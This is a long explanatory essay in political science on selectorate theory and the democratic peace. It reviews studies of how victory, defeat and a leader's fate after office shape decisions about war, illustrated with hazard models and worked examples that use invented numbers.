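The prediction that democracies fight harder depends on treating victory as a public good. Fearon notes that the results on war in *The Logic of Political Survival*, a later book by the same political scientists, depend heavily on the assumption that members of the winning coalition cannot take a disproportionate share of the benefits of victory. But victory may bring oil fields, confiscated land or control of a trade route, which a leader can hand to supporters.

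If victory in the example also brought spoils worth 50, divided equally among the coalition, each of 10 supporters would receive 5 and each of 500 would receive 0.1. The extra effort raises the chance of victory by 20 points, so it would be worth 1.2 to each supporter in the small coalition (0.2 for the public benefit and 1 for the spoils) and would cost 1. The one-party leader's supporters would then want it too. Any spoils worth more than 40 have this effect, so the theory no longer predicts that small-coalition leaders hold back when there is enough to plunder. These leaders may also be willing to fight at worse odds, because they have more to gain and can keep office after a defeat.

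A later version of the theory lets leaders choose what to fight for. Leaders with small coalitions seek territory and resources, while leaders with large coalitions seek changes in the defeated state's policies that benefit their own country as a whole. This can explain why democracies often install new governments in countries they defeat, whereas autocracies more often take land. But this version no longer predicts that democracies will always try harder, because effort now depends on what each side is fighting for.

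Fearon's own model explains peace between democracies by the gains from conquest and leaves out leaders' fear of losing office. Its main assumption is that citizens of a democracy give equal rights to people in any territory they conquer. Suppose each person earns 1, the highest tax a government can collect is 0.4, and war permanently destroys 5 per cent of income. An autocrat who conquers a neighbour of the same size can tax both populations and collect 0.76 per head of the original population. A democracy that conquers another democracy gains no one to exploit, and each of its citizens ends up with 0.95. Without the war, neither democracy would need an army against the other, and each citizen would have 1.

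A democracy may still want to fight an autocracy. If its citizens pay 0.1 in tax for defence, they each have 0.9 in peacetime, and would have 0.95 after a victory that removed the threat or 0.57 after defeat by the autocracy. The autocrat would lose everything in a defeat. Fearon shows that when people value each extra unit of income less than the last, this can make democracies the more aggressive side in a dispute with an autocracy. His model produces a democratic peace even though autocrats have more to lose from defeat, the opposite of what selectorate theory assumes. Debs and Goemans reach a similar view of the stakes by looking at what leaders lose when they are removed from office.

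Much depends on whether democracies treat conquered people as equals, and many did not when they ruled empires. In Fearon's model, democracies that exploit conquered people are more prone to conflict than those that give them full rights, although each citizen still gains less than an autocrat would because more people share the gains.

### Whether supporters would punish a lost war

Fearon also criticizes the book for assuming, in its retention condition, that supporters get the value of a war's outcome only if they keep the leader who produced it, even though the war is over before they decide whether to keep that leader.

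Without that assumption, neither the outcome nor the cost of the war effort would affect whether members of the large coalition keep the incumbent. They would compare a future reward of 0.2 from the incumbent with an expected 0.1 from a challenger, and keep the incumbent even after a defeat. A democratic leader would then have no special reason to fight harder or avoid risky wars, because defeat would not threaten the leader's hold on office.

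One reply is that supporters learn something about their leader from a defeat. Suppose they conclude that the leader will do worse than a challenger by 0.2 in future. Members of the large coalition would then switch, because they lose only 0.1 in expected rewards by doing so, but members of the one-party coalition would stay, because they would lose 9.9. The two leaders' situations therefore still differ, because the difference comes from the loyalty norm and doesn't depend on whether supporters are punishing a past failure or trying to avoid a future one.

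This reply makes the theory more plausible but changes its predictions. If supporters judge competence, it should matter whether the leader chose the war, how strong the enemy was, and whether anyone else could have won. A narrow defeat by a much stronger attacker might not weaken a leader's hold on office. Supporters who can see how much effort the leader put into the war should also be less impressed by a victory over a weak opponent that took enormous effort. The prediction that democratic leaders fight harder depends on supporters caring more about the result than about how the leader achieved it.

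### Who can insist on peace

In the example with two democracies, peace followed because whichever leader preferred the existing terms could keep them. Arena and Nicoletti, in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (*International Theory*, 2014), show that the theory's prediction of a democratic peace depends on modelling choices, such as letting either side impose peace, that its core assumptions do not justify.

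If that assumption is changed in the example, A's leader has an 80 per cent chance of keeping office by fighting, the same as A's chance of winning, and a 70 per cent chance in peace on the existing terms. To do better than war, A's leader needs a concession worth at least 0.2 to each supporter, which would raise the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.3, enough to hold off a strong challenger. But B's leader also has an advantage of only 0.1 in peacetime. Conceding 0.2 would mean certain removal, while fighting leaves a 20 per cent chance of keeping office. B's leader therefore refuses, and the two democracies go to war. If B were a one-party state, its leader could concede 0.2 and stay safely in office.

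Arena and Nicoletti replace the original assumption with ultimatum bargaining, in which one state makes a demand and the other must accept it or fight. War then becomes less likely as the winning coalition of the state making the demand grows, and more likely as the other state's coalition grows. The second effect can arise because a leader with a large coalition cannot risk making big concessions, as the example suggests. A large coalition also gives the leader making the demand a reason to ask for less, because a refusal means a war that could end in that leader's removal.

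These results imply that when a democracy makes a demand, war would be more likely if the other state were also a democracy than if it were an autocracy. That is the opposite of the democratic peace, which the theory was meant to explain.

Defenders of the original model can answer that few real disputes consist of one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A leader who badly wants peace can usually make a counter-offer, delay, or find something else to trade. But then the prediction comes from assumptions about how states negotiate, which selectorate theory does not cover. The objection weakens the explanation of peace between democracies much more than the argument about how hard leaders fight once a war has begun.

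Arena and Nicoletti also doubt that leaders with large coalitions must rely on public goods. These leaders may use club goods, which benefit everyone in a particular group but nobody outside it, such as a subsidy for all farmers. Arena and Nicoletti's revised theory still centres on the size of the winning coalition.

### Whether democracies win more often

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam compared how often different kinds of state won the interstate wars they had fought since 1816. They separated states that started wars from those that were attacked, because only the first group had chosen to fight at that moment. In *Democracies at War* (2002) they report these rates:

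| Type of state | Won when it started the war | Won when it was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |
| Mixed regime | 58% | 40% |

Every type of state did better in wars it started. Democracies did best in both columns, and they kept an advantage when Reiter and Stam controlled for things like military strength, allies and terrain. They attribute this partly to democracies choosing their wars carefully, because democratic leaders fear the voters and get better information from open debate. They also argue that soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle.

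The win rates fit selectorate theory less well than they first appear to. If democracies won mainly because they chose their wars carefully, their lead over dictatorships should be much larger among states that started wars than among targets, but it is 33 points among the former and 29 among the latter. However, democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, so their lead there could not have been much larger. The theory also predicts that democracies will do well as targets, because they should try harder whoever started the war.

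The 93 per cent figure also comes from only about 15 wars, so reclassifying two of the victories would lower it by 13 points. Critics have disputed how Reiter and Stam classified or interpreted the Russo-Polish War of 1920, the Sinai War of 1956, the Six-Day War of 1967 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Reiter has answered these criticisms case by case.

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, challenges two more general choices in Reiter and Stam's data. They left out wars that ended in a draw, which favours any state that tends to settle for a stalemate when it cannot win. They also grouped states that joined a war already under way with those that started it or were its original targets. When Downes included draws and put joiners in a separate category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether they had started the war, joined it or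 been attacked.

The non-significant result shows that democracies' advantage depends on debatable coding choices, but it comes from a small set of wars and does not prove that they have no advantage. Leaving out draws is hard to justify, because a leader who starts a war that ends in a stalemate has not shown the foresight that the theory predicts.

Downes also examines Lyndon Johnson's decision to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam in 1965. Johnson and his advisers seriously doubted they could win, but he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his domestic programme, so democratic politics pushed him towards a war with poor odds. Selectorate theory can treat this as the exception in which peace would also do the leader serious political harm, but if such cases are common, the rule that democracies start only wars they expect to win will often fail.

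The theory's proponents tested it on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions were more selective than others about entering wars when victory was not close to certain. They were also more selective about disputes short of war, but to a lesser degree. The odds of victory made no such difference to whether leaders with small coalitions fought. These results held when the tests compared each country only with itself at other times. However, the tests used the early index of W, so the results can't separate the effect of coalition size from that of other features of democratic government.

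Even if democracies win more often, they may do so for reasons outside selectorate theory. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, in *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory*, look at the number of states fighting on each side, which is a different sense of "coalition" from the one in selectorate theory. Their examples include the Korean War of 1950–53 and the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States led large groups of allies. A democracy with many partners may win without spending more of its own resources. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, argue that autocrats more often face a commitment problem with their generals, which stops the generals from using their expertise on the battlefield.

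### Mobilisation and casualties

Wartime spending is a more direct test of the effort prediction than win rates are. In one such test, the theory's proponents found that democracies try harder than autocracies if a war is not over quickly, and demobilise much more slowly afterwards. But Reiter and Stam found no evidence that democracies put a larger share of their resources into their wars.

The two results may differ because they cover different wars and measure effort differently. A democracy that picks weak opponents will often win before it needs to mobilise much, so its average effort may look low even if it would have committed far more resources to a hard war. Testing the prediction therefore requires comparing states that faced similar difficulties, and there are few long wars in which to do so. Bennett and Stam found in 1998 that the democratic advantage shrinks as wars drag on,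 which fits poorly with the prediction that democracies will commit more resources than their opponents when victory does not come quickly.

In *Bear Any Burden?* (2010), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined military and civilian deaths in interstate wars from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer people. They attribute this to several policies. Democracies build stronger armed forces, fight alongside powerful partners, use battlefield strategies that lead to fewer casualties and tend to fight away from their own borders.

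These findings support part of selectorate theory, since spending on weapons and training before and during a war is a form of effort. They also suggest that democratic leaders have a particular reason to avoid deaths, which supporters notice more than a small loss of income. In the 1999 model, the losses from fighting fall on all citizens alike, and a larger coalition reduces only the financial cost of war for each supporter. It does not reduce the harm a death does to a family. A leader with a large coalition may therefore spend freely on a war but be very reluctant to accept casualties.

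## What victory and defeat do to a leader's chances of staying in office

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions are more likely than others to lose office after a defeat, and its claims about how much effort leaders put into wars and which opponents they choose follow from that prediction. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested the prediction by recording how long leaders stayed in office after wars. The earliest results seemed to fit the theory. Later studies found that defeat shortened the tenure of autocrats but had no clear effect on that of democratic leaders.

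### The first estimates

Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995), in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, studied leaders whose countries took part in international wars between 1816 and 1975 and asked how long they stayed in office after the war began. They used a Weibull regression, a hazard model in which the risk of losing office can rise or fall steadily over time. The hazard after t years is

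h(t) = λ p t^(p − 1)

If p is 1, the risk stays constant. If p is 0.5, a leader who has survived for four years faces half the risk of one who has survived for one. The value of λ depends on the leader's circumstances. In simplified form, the equation for it is

log λ = a + b₁T + b₂(T × D) + b₃L + b₄C

T is the leader's time in office before the war, D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise, L is 1 for a defeat, and C is the cost of the war. A positive coefficient means a higher risk of losing office.

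Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson found that long experience in office protected authoritarian leaders after they went to war much more than it protected democratic leaders. Defeat and high costs raised the risk of losing office for leaders of all types. Authoritarian leaders tended to go to war later in their tenure than democratic leaders, and democratic leaders chose wars with a lower risk of defeat. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson derived seven hypotheses from their model and tested four, and the data supported all four.

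Debs and Goemans point out that this equation has a single coefficient for defeat, b₃, whatever the regime type, so in the model losing a war multiplies the risk of losing office by the same factor in a democracy and a dictatorship. Testing whether the factor differs would require another term, L × D. The finding that defeat hurts all types of leaders therefore doesn't show which type it hurts more.

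If defeat multiplies every leader's risk of losing office by the same factor, it adds more to the risk of leaders whose risk was already higher. If a democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of losing office each year and an autocrat has a 10 per cent chance, a defeat that doubles both risks adds 20 percentage points to the first and 10 to the second. That difference would be consistent with selectorate theory, but the 1995 equation assumes the equal multiplier and so provides no evidence for it.

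A second problem is that the sample includes only leaders who went to war. Suppose 30 per cent of the winners and 50 per cent of the losers lose office within two years. If 30 per cent of leaders at peace would also have lost office in that time, victory does not improve a leader's chances of staying in office and defeat reduces them. If 50 per cent would have, victory improves those chances and defeat does not change them. A leader deciding whether to fight needs to know which is true, and a sample without leaders at peace cannot show it.

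### Comparing leaders at war with leaders at peace

A 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans compared leaders in conflicts with leaders who stayed out of them. It used a Cox model, which estimates how much events such as a lost war multiply a leader's risk of losing office, without assuming that the underlying risk changes over time in a particular way. Some countries change leaders often for reasons that the data do not capture. The model multiplies the risk of every leader in such a country by a number above 1, so that it does not attribute the frequent turnover to an unrelated war.

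The results were the reverse of the expected pattern. The outcome of a war affected how long nondemocratic leaders stayed in office but had no significant effect on how long democratic leaders did.

Debs and Goemans repeated the analysis with 9,424 observations of 1,860 leaders from 1919 to 2003, this time estimating the effects of victory and defeat separately for democratic and nondemocratic leaders. For nondemocratic leaders the coefficient was −2.595 for victory and 0.843 for defeat. In a hazard model a coefficient b multiplies the risk by e^b, so victory cut the risk of losing office to about 7 per cent of its usual level and defeat raised it to about 2.3 times that level. For democratic leaders neither coefficient was statistically significant.

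The estimate for victory is probably less precise than it looks, because most leaders in most years are at peace, and only some of those who fight are autocrats who win. If 10 of the winning autocrats would normally have lost office over some period and only one did, the hazard ratio would be about 0.1, and two more removals would triple it.

The difference between autocrats and democrats is also less certain than the separate results suggest, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups do not differ significantly. If, for example, the coefficient for defeat were 0.8 for autocrats, with a standard error of 0.35, and 0.3 for democrats, with a standard error of 0.4, only the first would pass the usual test of being more than twice its standard error. But the difference of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.53, so it could easily be due to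 chance. When Debs and Goemans tested the difference directly, it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Their data therefore give fairly good evidence that war outcomes affect whether autocrats stay in office, and weaker evidence that the effect is larger for autocrats than for democrats.

Autocrats last roughly twice as long in office as democrats, so their ordinary risk of losing office is about half as high. A defeat slightly more than doubles that risk, which brings it to about the level a democratic leader faces in peacetime. The estimates therefore don't imply that a defeated autocrat is in more danger than a defeated democrat. But a leader considering war has reason to care about the change in risk, and on these figures war changes an autocrat's prospects a great deal and a democrat's very little. The one-party leader in the earlier example with invented numbers kept office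 after victory, defeat or peace, which fits badly with a hazard ratio of 2.3 for defeated autocrats.

Part of the autocrats' higher risk may come from victors, who sometimes depose the rulers they defeat. An occupying army can remove a dictator whose supporters are still loyal. Selectorate theory's retention condition covers only removal by the coalition, so these cases would not contradict it, but they would still matter to a ruler deciding whether to fight.

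The competing-risks model in Chiozza and Goemans's 2011 book treats regular loss of office and forcible removal as independent risks. This is a strong assumption, because a ruler who expects a coup may resign first. Chiozza and Goemans checked it with two statistical tests, one of which almost never rejected it. The other, which splits the data at random and compares the halves, rejected it in six of the eight tests they ran separately by regime type. That test's result can change with each split, and they concluded that the assumption was reasonable overall. But their estimates for particular kinds of regime depend on it more than their results for all leaders do.

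### Whether democratic leaders avoid the wars that would cost them office

Selectorate theory can explain why democratic leaders seem to survive defeat so well. It predicts that they avoid wars they might lose. If they do, the leaders who would have been punished most for losing never appear among the losers, and the data show few punishments because the threat of punishment deterred those leaders from fighting.

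If democratic leaders chose their wars carefully, few would be defeated, and estimates of how defeat affects their hold on office would be imprecise. Careful choice could also change which leaders are defeated. For example, 100 democratic leaders might each have a 20 per cent risk of losing office in peacetime and a 60 per cent chance of winning a war they are considering. Defeat would certainly remove 50 of them from office, but the other 50 are popular enough that it would raise their risk only to 30 per cent. If only the popular 50 fight, 20 of them lose the war, and about six of those 20 lose office, when four would have done so anyway. In the data, defeat would appear to add ten percentage points to a leader's risk, although the average effect across all 100 leaders would have been 45 points.

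Selection can also make defeat look worse than it is. Leaders who are about to lose office may start a risky war because they have little left to lose. If 90 per cent of them would have fallen anyway and all of them fall after a defeat, defeat has raised their risk by ten percentage points. If ordinary leaders at peace have a 20 per cent risk, comparing the two groups would make the increase look like 80 points. Correcting for selection would therefore not necessarily make democratic leaders look more vulnerable.

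The selection argument also does not explain the results for autocrats. According to selectorate theory and its proponents' own tests, leaders with small coalitions do little to avoid wars they might lose, so the record of defeated autocrats should be close to the true effect of defeat. In that record, their risk of losing office more than doubles. Even if selection could hide punishment in democracies, the theory needs a separate explanation for punishment in autocracies.

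In Debs and Goemans's bargaining model, leaders anticipate how a war would affect their tenure and what would happen to them after they lost office, and they choose between war and concessions accordingly. Debs and Goemans report that the model correctly predicts which kinds of nondemocratic regime become involved in wars. It also offers an explanation for the democratic peace, because leaders whose tenure depends little on the outcome of a dispute can make concessions at little risk to their hold on office.

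This answers the complaint that the estimates ignore what leaders expect. It is a weaker defence of the estimates for democratic leaders, because the model starts from effects observed in wars that leaders chose to fight. If democratic leaders avoid wars that would get them punished, the model understates the punishment. And its successful predictions concern autocracies, where this selection argument is weakest.

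The best evidence would come from defeats that leaders had no chance to avoid. When a stronger neighbour suddenly invades a democracy, the democracy's leader has not chosen the war expecting to win it, so what happens to that leader would show the effect of defeat without this selection. Such cases are rare, and they are also hard to interpret because the public may not blame a leader for a war that someone else started.

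### Who takes the blame

Most of these studies assume that whoever holds office when a war ends will answer for the result. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, argues that the public first asks who was responsible for the war. She defines a culpable leader as one who is in office when a war begins, or who comes to power during it with a political connection to a culpable predecessor. By this definition, Lyndon Johnson was a culpable leader in Vietnam. His successor, Richard Nixon, was not, because he came from the other party. If Johnson's vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, had won the 1968 election, he would have been culpable too.

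Using her own dataset, Croco found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost wars but spared other leaders who lost. She also found that culpable leaders were more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. The data cover 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders, according to her presentation slides, *Understanding Leader Behavior*. If each state had one leader when its war began, about 105 of the leaders, just over a quarter, took office during the war. Her analysis of war outcomes controls for the balance of forces, the enemy's aims and whether the state joined the war voluntarily. These controls matter because a leader who chooses a war may choose one that is easy to win.

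A leader whom the public blames for a war has a reason to keep fighting even when losing. Suppose that settling now would mean an 80 per cent chance of losing office. Fighting on offers a one in four chance of turning the war around, which would cut the risk to 20 per cent, but otherwise leads to a worse defeat and a risk of 90 per cent. The overall risk from fighting on is then 72.5 per cent, so the leader continues, even if the country would be better off accepting the smaller defeat. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. A successor from the opposition, whom the public doesn't blame for the war, can settle without the same risk of losing office.

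Culpability may also explain some of the weak results for democracies. Suppose voters remove a prime minister during a failing war, and the opposition leader takes over, concedes defeat and wins the next election. A dataset that attributes each outcome to whoever governed at the end would record an unpunished defeat, although voters had punished the leader who took them into the war. Democracies change leaders more often than autocracies do, so this error would affect them more. Chiozza and Goemans's later model partly guards against it by including a separate variable for leaders who inherited a conflict.

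In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco develops the argument at book length and applies it to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She concludes that research should look at individual leaders' attributes instead of grouping leaders by regime type. She argues that a president who started a war has reason to continue it even after the public has turned against it.

Researchers have found similar patterns in civil wars. Prorok, in a doctoral dissertation, argues that leaders who are responsible for a civil war are more likely to be punished for performing poorly in it, and so prolong wars they are losing. The punishment can come from inside the government. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, notes that nearly a quarter of the coups attempted worldwide since 1950 occurred during civil wars, and argues that a leader's responsibility for the war affects who attempts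 a coup.

Neither side of the dispute fully accounts for a public that blames leaders only for wars they are responsible for. Selectorate theory's basic condition gives a defeat the same weight whether the leader chose the war or inherited it, and regime type, which both sides rely on, doesn't measure responsibility. But blame alone isn't enough to remove a leader, and a dictator whom the whole country holds responsible for a disaster may stay in power because nobody is able to act.

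### Which autocrats can lose office over a war

Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure*, consider both whether people saw the leader as culpable and whether the country's institutions made the leader vulnerable to removal, two factors they argue earlier research neglected. Vulnerability varies greatly among nondemocracies. The head of a ruling party with a working politburo has colleagues who can meet and vote against him, whereas a ruler who appoints every general and whose relatives run the security services does not.

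Their hazard analysis covers leaders who fought wars from 1945 onward and controls for the leader's age on taking office, recent economic growth, civil war and whether the leader founded the state. They found that war outcomes had the greatest effect on the tenure of leaders who were both culpable and vulnerable.

This helps show how studies of "democrats" and "autocrats" could disagree. If defeat quadrupled the risk of losing office for accountable autocrats and multiplied it by 1.3 for the others, and the two groups were the same size, a model that grouped all autocrats together could produce a ratio of about 2.3. That is close to Debs and Goemans's figure, but it would describe neither group. A different mix of regimes in another period would give a different ratio, even if each type of regime treated its leaders as before.

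The sample limits what Croco and Weeks can show because it leaves out both world wars, in which defeat brought down several regimes. Like the 1995 study, it also covers only leaders who went to war, so it allows a comparison of winners with losers but doesn't show whether either did better than they would have at peace.

The result is somewhat awkward for selectorate theory, which distinguishes a junta from a personal dictatorship mainly by the size of the selectorate. Croco and Weeks instead look at whether supporters have the institutional means to remove the leader. These explanations overlap, because officers who can remove a leader can often expect to serve the next one, but existing measures of W and S are too coarse to separate the two explanations.

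### Time in office

*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith 2025) revisits the 1995 finding that long experience protects authoritarian leaders who go to war. It builds on Melnick and colleagues' account of how coalition members grow more secure as a leader's tenure lengthens. A foreign policy failure is therefore less likely to turn supporters against a long-serving autocrat than against a new one.

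In the model, supporters compare the leader with a replacement. The leader's margin, M, is the value of the goods that supporters expect from the leader plus the leader's general popularity and the cost of removing them, minus what a new leader would be worth. Events outside the leader's control move this margin up or down at random, with standard deviation σ. An international dispute adds another random element, with standard deviation γ. If the dispute is worth q to supporters on average, the leader's chance of staying in office is

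- Φ(M/σ) without a dispute
- Φ((M + q)/√(σ² + γ²)) with one

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value. The table sets σ and γ to 1 and q to 0, so the dispute brings risk but no average gain or loss, and it leaves out what the leader spends on the dispute.

| Leader (invented numbers) | M | Chance of keeping office without a dispute | With a dispute |
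|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of any regime about to fall | −1 | 16% | 24% |
| Typical democratic leader or new autocrat | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| Long-serving autocrat | 3 | 99.9% | 98% |

A dispute lowers the typical democratic leader's chance of staying in office by eight points and the established autocrat's by less than two. It helps a leader who is about to lose office, because only an unusual event could save them. The model therefore predicts that democratic leaders will be cautious throughout their time in office unless they are close to losing it, and that autocrats will start more disputes the longer they are in office. It also predicts that autocrats will put less diplomatic and military effort into disputes over time, because private rewards win them more loyalty as their coalition settles.

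Valenzuela Correa and Smith illustrate these differences with three leaders. Menachem Begin ordered an air strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before Israel's election in June 1981, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its closest rival. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the failure at Suez in 1956, about 18 months into his tenure. Saddam Hussein, who had governed Iraq for more than ten years when he invaded Kuwait, suffered a heavy defeat in 1991 and kept power because his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

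They then examined militarised disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New leaders had similarly low rates of involvement whatever the size of their coalition. Over time the rate fell slightly for democratic leaders and rose for autocrats, most clearly in disputes they initiated.

This pattern fits the model, but it concerns when leaders enter disputes and is only indirect evidence of what defeat does to them. Weaker autocrats tend to fall before reaching 15 years in office, so those who last that long may have been secure and aggressive from the start. By contrast, Bak (2020), whose work Valenzuela Correa and Smith discuss, divides autocratic rule into an early power struggle, consolidation and decline, and argues that conflict is most likely during consolidation.

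Chiozza and Goemans (2011) tested more directly whether the effect of each kind of conflict on the risk of removal changed the longer a leader had governed. For autocrats who lost a war, they found no sign that the effect on forcible removal changed with time. Established autocrats may still be able to lose wars safely, because the test concerns the factor by which defeat multiplies the risk. If defeat always doubles it, a new autocrat's annual risk might rise from 20 to 40 per cent and an established one's from 2 to 4 per cent, so the established autocrat would have much less reason to fear a lost war. The data also include few autocrats who lost wars, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

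## How fear of exile, prison or death changes a leader's bargaining

A hazard model that counts every loss of office alike does not distinguish a prime minister who is voted out from a president whom soldiers remove at gunpoint. Debs and Goemans also track what happens to leaders afterwards, and report in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that 41 per cent of nondemocratic leaders suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office, compared with 7 per cent of democratic leaders.

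### What happens to leaders after they lose office

The way a leader leaves office affects their later fate even more than the type of regime does. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) traced the fate of leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left in a regular manner, about 8 per cent were punished in the following year. Of those who left irregularly, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison, 18 per cent lost their lives and 20 per cent escaped punishment.

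Goemans recorded the most severe punishment each leader suffered within a year of leaving office, counting house arrest as prison and refuge in a foreign embassy as exile. He left out later punishments because they might be a response to something the leader did after leaving office.

People who seize power by force often exile, imprison or kill the leader they replace, because a deposed ruler who remains free at home can rally supporters and try to return. Occupying armies have the same reason to get rid of the old rulers. An opposition party that wins an election has much less to fear, since its defeated rival normally has to win another election to come back.

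Much of the gap in punishment rates between democratic and nondemocratic leaders could come from how they leave office. If the manner of leaving were all that mattered, the 41 per cent rate for nondemocratic leaders would mean that a little under half of them left irregularly. The 7 per cent rate for democratic leaders is close to the rate for regular exits.

About half of the punishments after an irregular exit were exile, which can be comfortable. Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, fled in 1979 and lived in Saudi Arabia until his death. Some leaders who see a coup coming resign in return for a promise of safety. If the resignation follows the rules, the data record a regular exit without punishment. The 80 per cent rate therefore partly describes leaders who had no chance to make such a deal.

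### How the value of office enters the bargain

In Debs and Goemans's model, leaders care about what their country gets from a dispute and about their own future. A leader's utility is

zv + O + (I − O) × Pr(staying in office, given z and whether there was a war) − c

Here z is the share of the disputed good that the country obtains, and v is the value the leader puts on the whole good. The value of being in office is I, the value of being out of office is O, and the cost of war is c, which is zero if the two sides settle. The leader is certain of at least O and gains a further I − O by staying in power.

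Selectorate theory is mostly about the value of holding office, and Debs and Goemans add the value of life after losing it. The difference between the two is large for a ruler who expects prison or death after losing office, even if office brings little money.

In an example with invented numbers, two leaders in identical positions dispute something that each values at 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each leader's payoff by 0.05. A leader's chance of staying in office is 0.9 after a victory, 0.3 after a defeat and 0.5 after an even peaceful split. Going to war therefore gives a leader a 0.6 chance of staying in office, the average of 0.9 and 0.3.

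| Outcome (invented numbers, leaving out O, which is the same in every case) | I − O = 2 | I − O = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Even peaceful split | 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.50 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
| War | 0.5 − 0.05 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.65 | 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63 |

If office is worth 1, the left-hand column describes a leader for whom losing it is worth −1, perhaps because it means execution. The right-hand column describes a leader whose retirement would be worth 0.7. Both leaders who fear execution prefer war to the even split, and both with a safe retirement prefer the split. The preference switches from the split to war when I − O rises above 0.5.

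An uneven split would not help the frightened leaders if a bigger share raises one leader's chance of survival by as much as it lowers the other's. Their chances would always add up to 1 after a settlement, compared with 1.2 after a war. Because each leader values office so highly, no division of the prize makes up for the 0.2 difference, so no bargain exists.

The result depends on war improving the average leader's chance of staying in office. If a defeated leader stayed in office only one time in ten, the average chance after a war would be 0.5, the same as after the split. Both leaders would then prefer to settle, however much they feared losing office. A harsh fate after losing office makes a leader care more about how war affects the chance of staying in power, and that effect can favour peace as well as war.

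Debs and Goemans explain the democratic peace partly by the safer life that democratic leaders can expect after office and partly by the small effect that disputes have on those leaders' tenure. To isolate the effect of tenure, suppose that I − O is 1 for everyone and that a democratic leader has a 0.5 chance of staying in office whatever happens. An autocrat's chances after war and after an even split are the same as before, and each additional tenth of the prize obtained peacefully raises the autocrat's chance of staying in office by six percentage points.

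| Leaders in dispute (invented numbers) | Smallest share each will accept | Divisions that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Two autocrats | 0.53 each | None |
| An autocrat and a democrat | 0.53 for the autocrat, 0.45 for the democrat | The autocrat gets between 0.53 and 0.55 |
| Two democrats | 0.45 each | Either side gets between 0.45 and 0.55 |

The two democrats have the same range of possible deals as the unified states in Fearon's model, because the dispute does not affect their hold on office. The democrat who faces an autocrat keeps the peace by accepting less than half.

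In selectorate theory, by contrast, a leader with a large coalition can lose office over a big concession, as in the earlier example of two democracies that went to war. The theories therefore disagree partly about whether voters punish a leader who gives way peacefully. Most evidence on tenure comes from wars, so it is a poor guide to this question. Defeats in international crises are closer to peaceful concessions, and Goemans found that they raised the risk of irregular removal but not of regular removal. This finding favours Debs and Goemans's theory, although crisis defeats are public, and voters may never hear of a quiet concession.

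Debs and Goemans's successful predictions about which autocrats get involved in wars come from comparing civilian dictators, military dictators and monarchs, who differ in how much a war affects their tenure and in what they can expect after losing office. Comparing autocrats only with one another is sensible because it leaves out differences between democracies and autocracies in trade, alliances or political values that could also account for war. But a random ranking of three types of ruler would be right one time in six, so this success is modest support for a model meant to cover all regimes.

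### Why a losing leader may keep fighting

Goemans first developed the argument about punishment in *War and Punishment* (2000), a book about why leaders continue wars they expect to lose. It groups regimes by what their leaders can expect after a small loss and after a large one.

A democratic leader may lose office after a small or a large loss, but will probably retire safely. A dictator who relies on harsh repression can usually survive a small loss and is in serious danger only after a large one. Other regimes fall in between, repressing part of the population but not enough to stay in power after a disappointing war. Their leaders may face a coup or a revolution even if they settle for a small loss, and the punishment is no worse if they fight on and lose badly.

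Suppose each leader is losing a war and can either settle now for a small loss or fight on, with a one in five chance of a victory that would remove the danger of punishment and a four in five chance of a large loss.

| Regime (invented numbers) | Chance of punishment after a small loss | After a large loss | If the leader fights on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Harsh dictatorship | 10% | 75% | 60% |
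| In-between regime | 70% | 75% | 60% |

The dictator should settle, because fighting on makes punishment six times as likely. The leader of the in-between regime should fight on, despite an equally poor chance of winning. The democratic leader risks almost nothing but office, although one whom voters blame for the war may still gamble to stay in power.

Goemans's main cases come from the First World War. Summarising them in 2008, he argued that the fate the German and Russian leaders expected explains why they continued a war they realised they were losing, whereas the overall probability of losing office cannot explain why leaders kept fighting for four years. The two monarchs' fates were in line with such fears. Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II in July 1918, and Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands that November.

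The later statistics give the argument mixed support. They confirm that defeat is especially dangerous for leaders of mixed regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. But they treat all lost wars alike, so they do not show that small and large losses are equally dangerous. Losing a crisis, a smaller setback, adds only about four percentage points to the chance that a mixed-regime leader will be removed irregularly within five years, while losing a war adds nearly thirty. However, the book is about leaders who face settling a war after a million deaths, which is different from giving way in a crisis.

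### Which kind of insecurity leads to conflict

Insecurity in office, by itself, seems to make leaders less likely to start conflicts abroad. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans examined about 1,360 leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Many people suspect the opposite, that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to win back support, which political scientists call the diversionary use of force.

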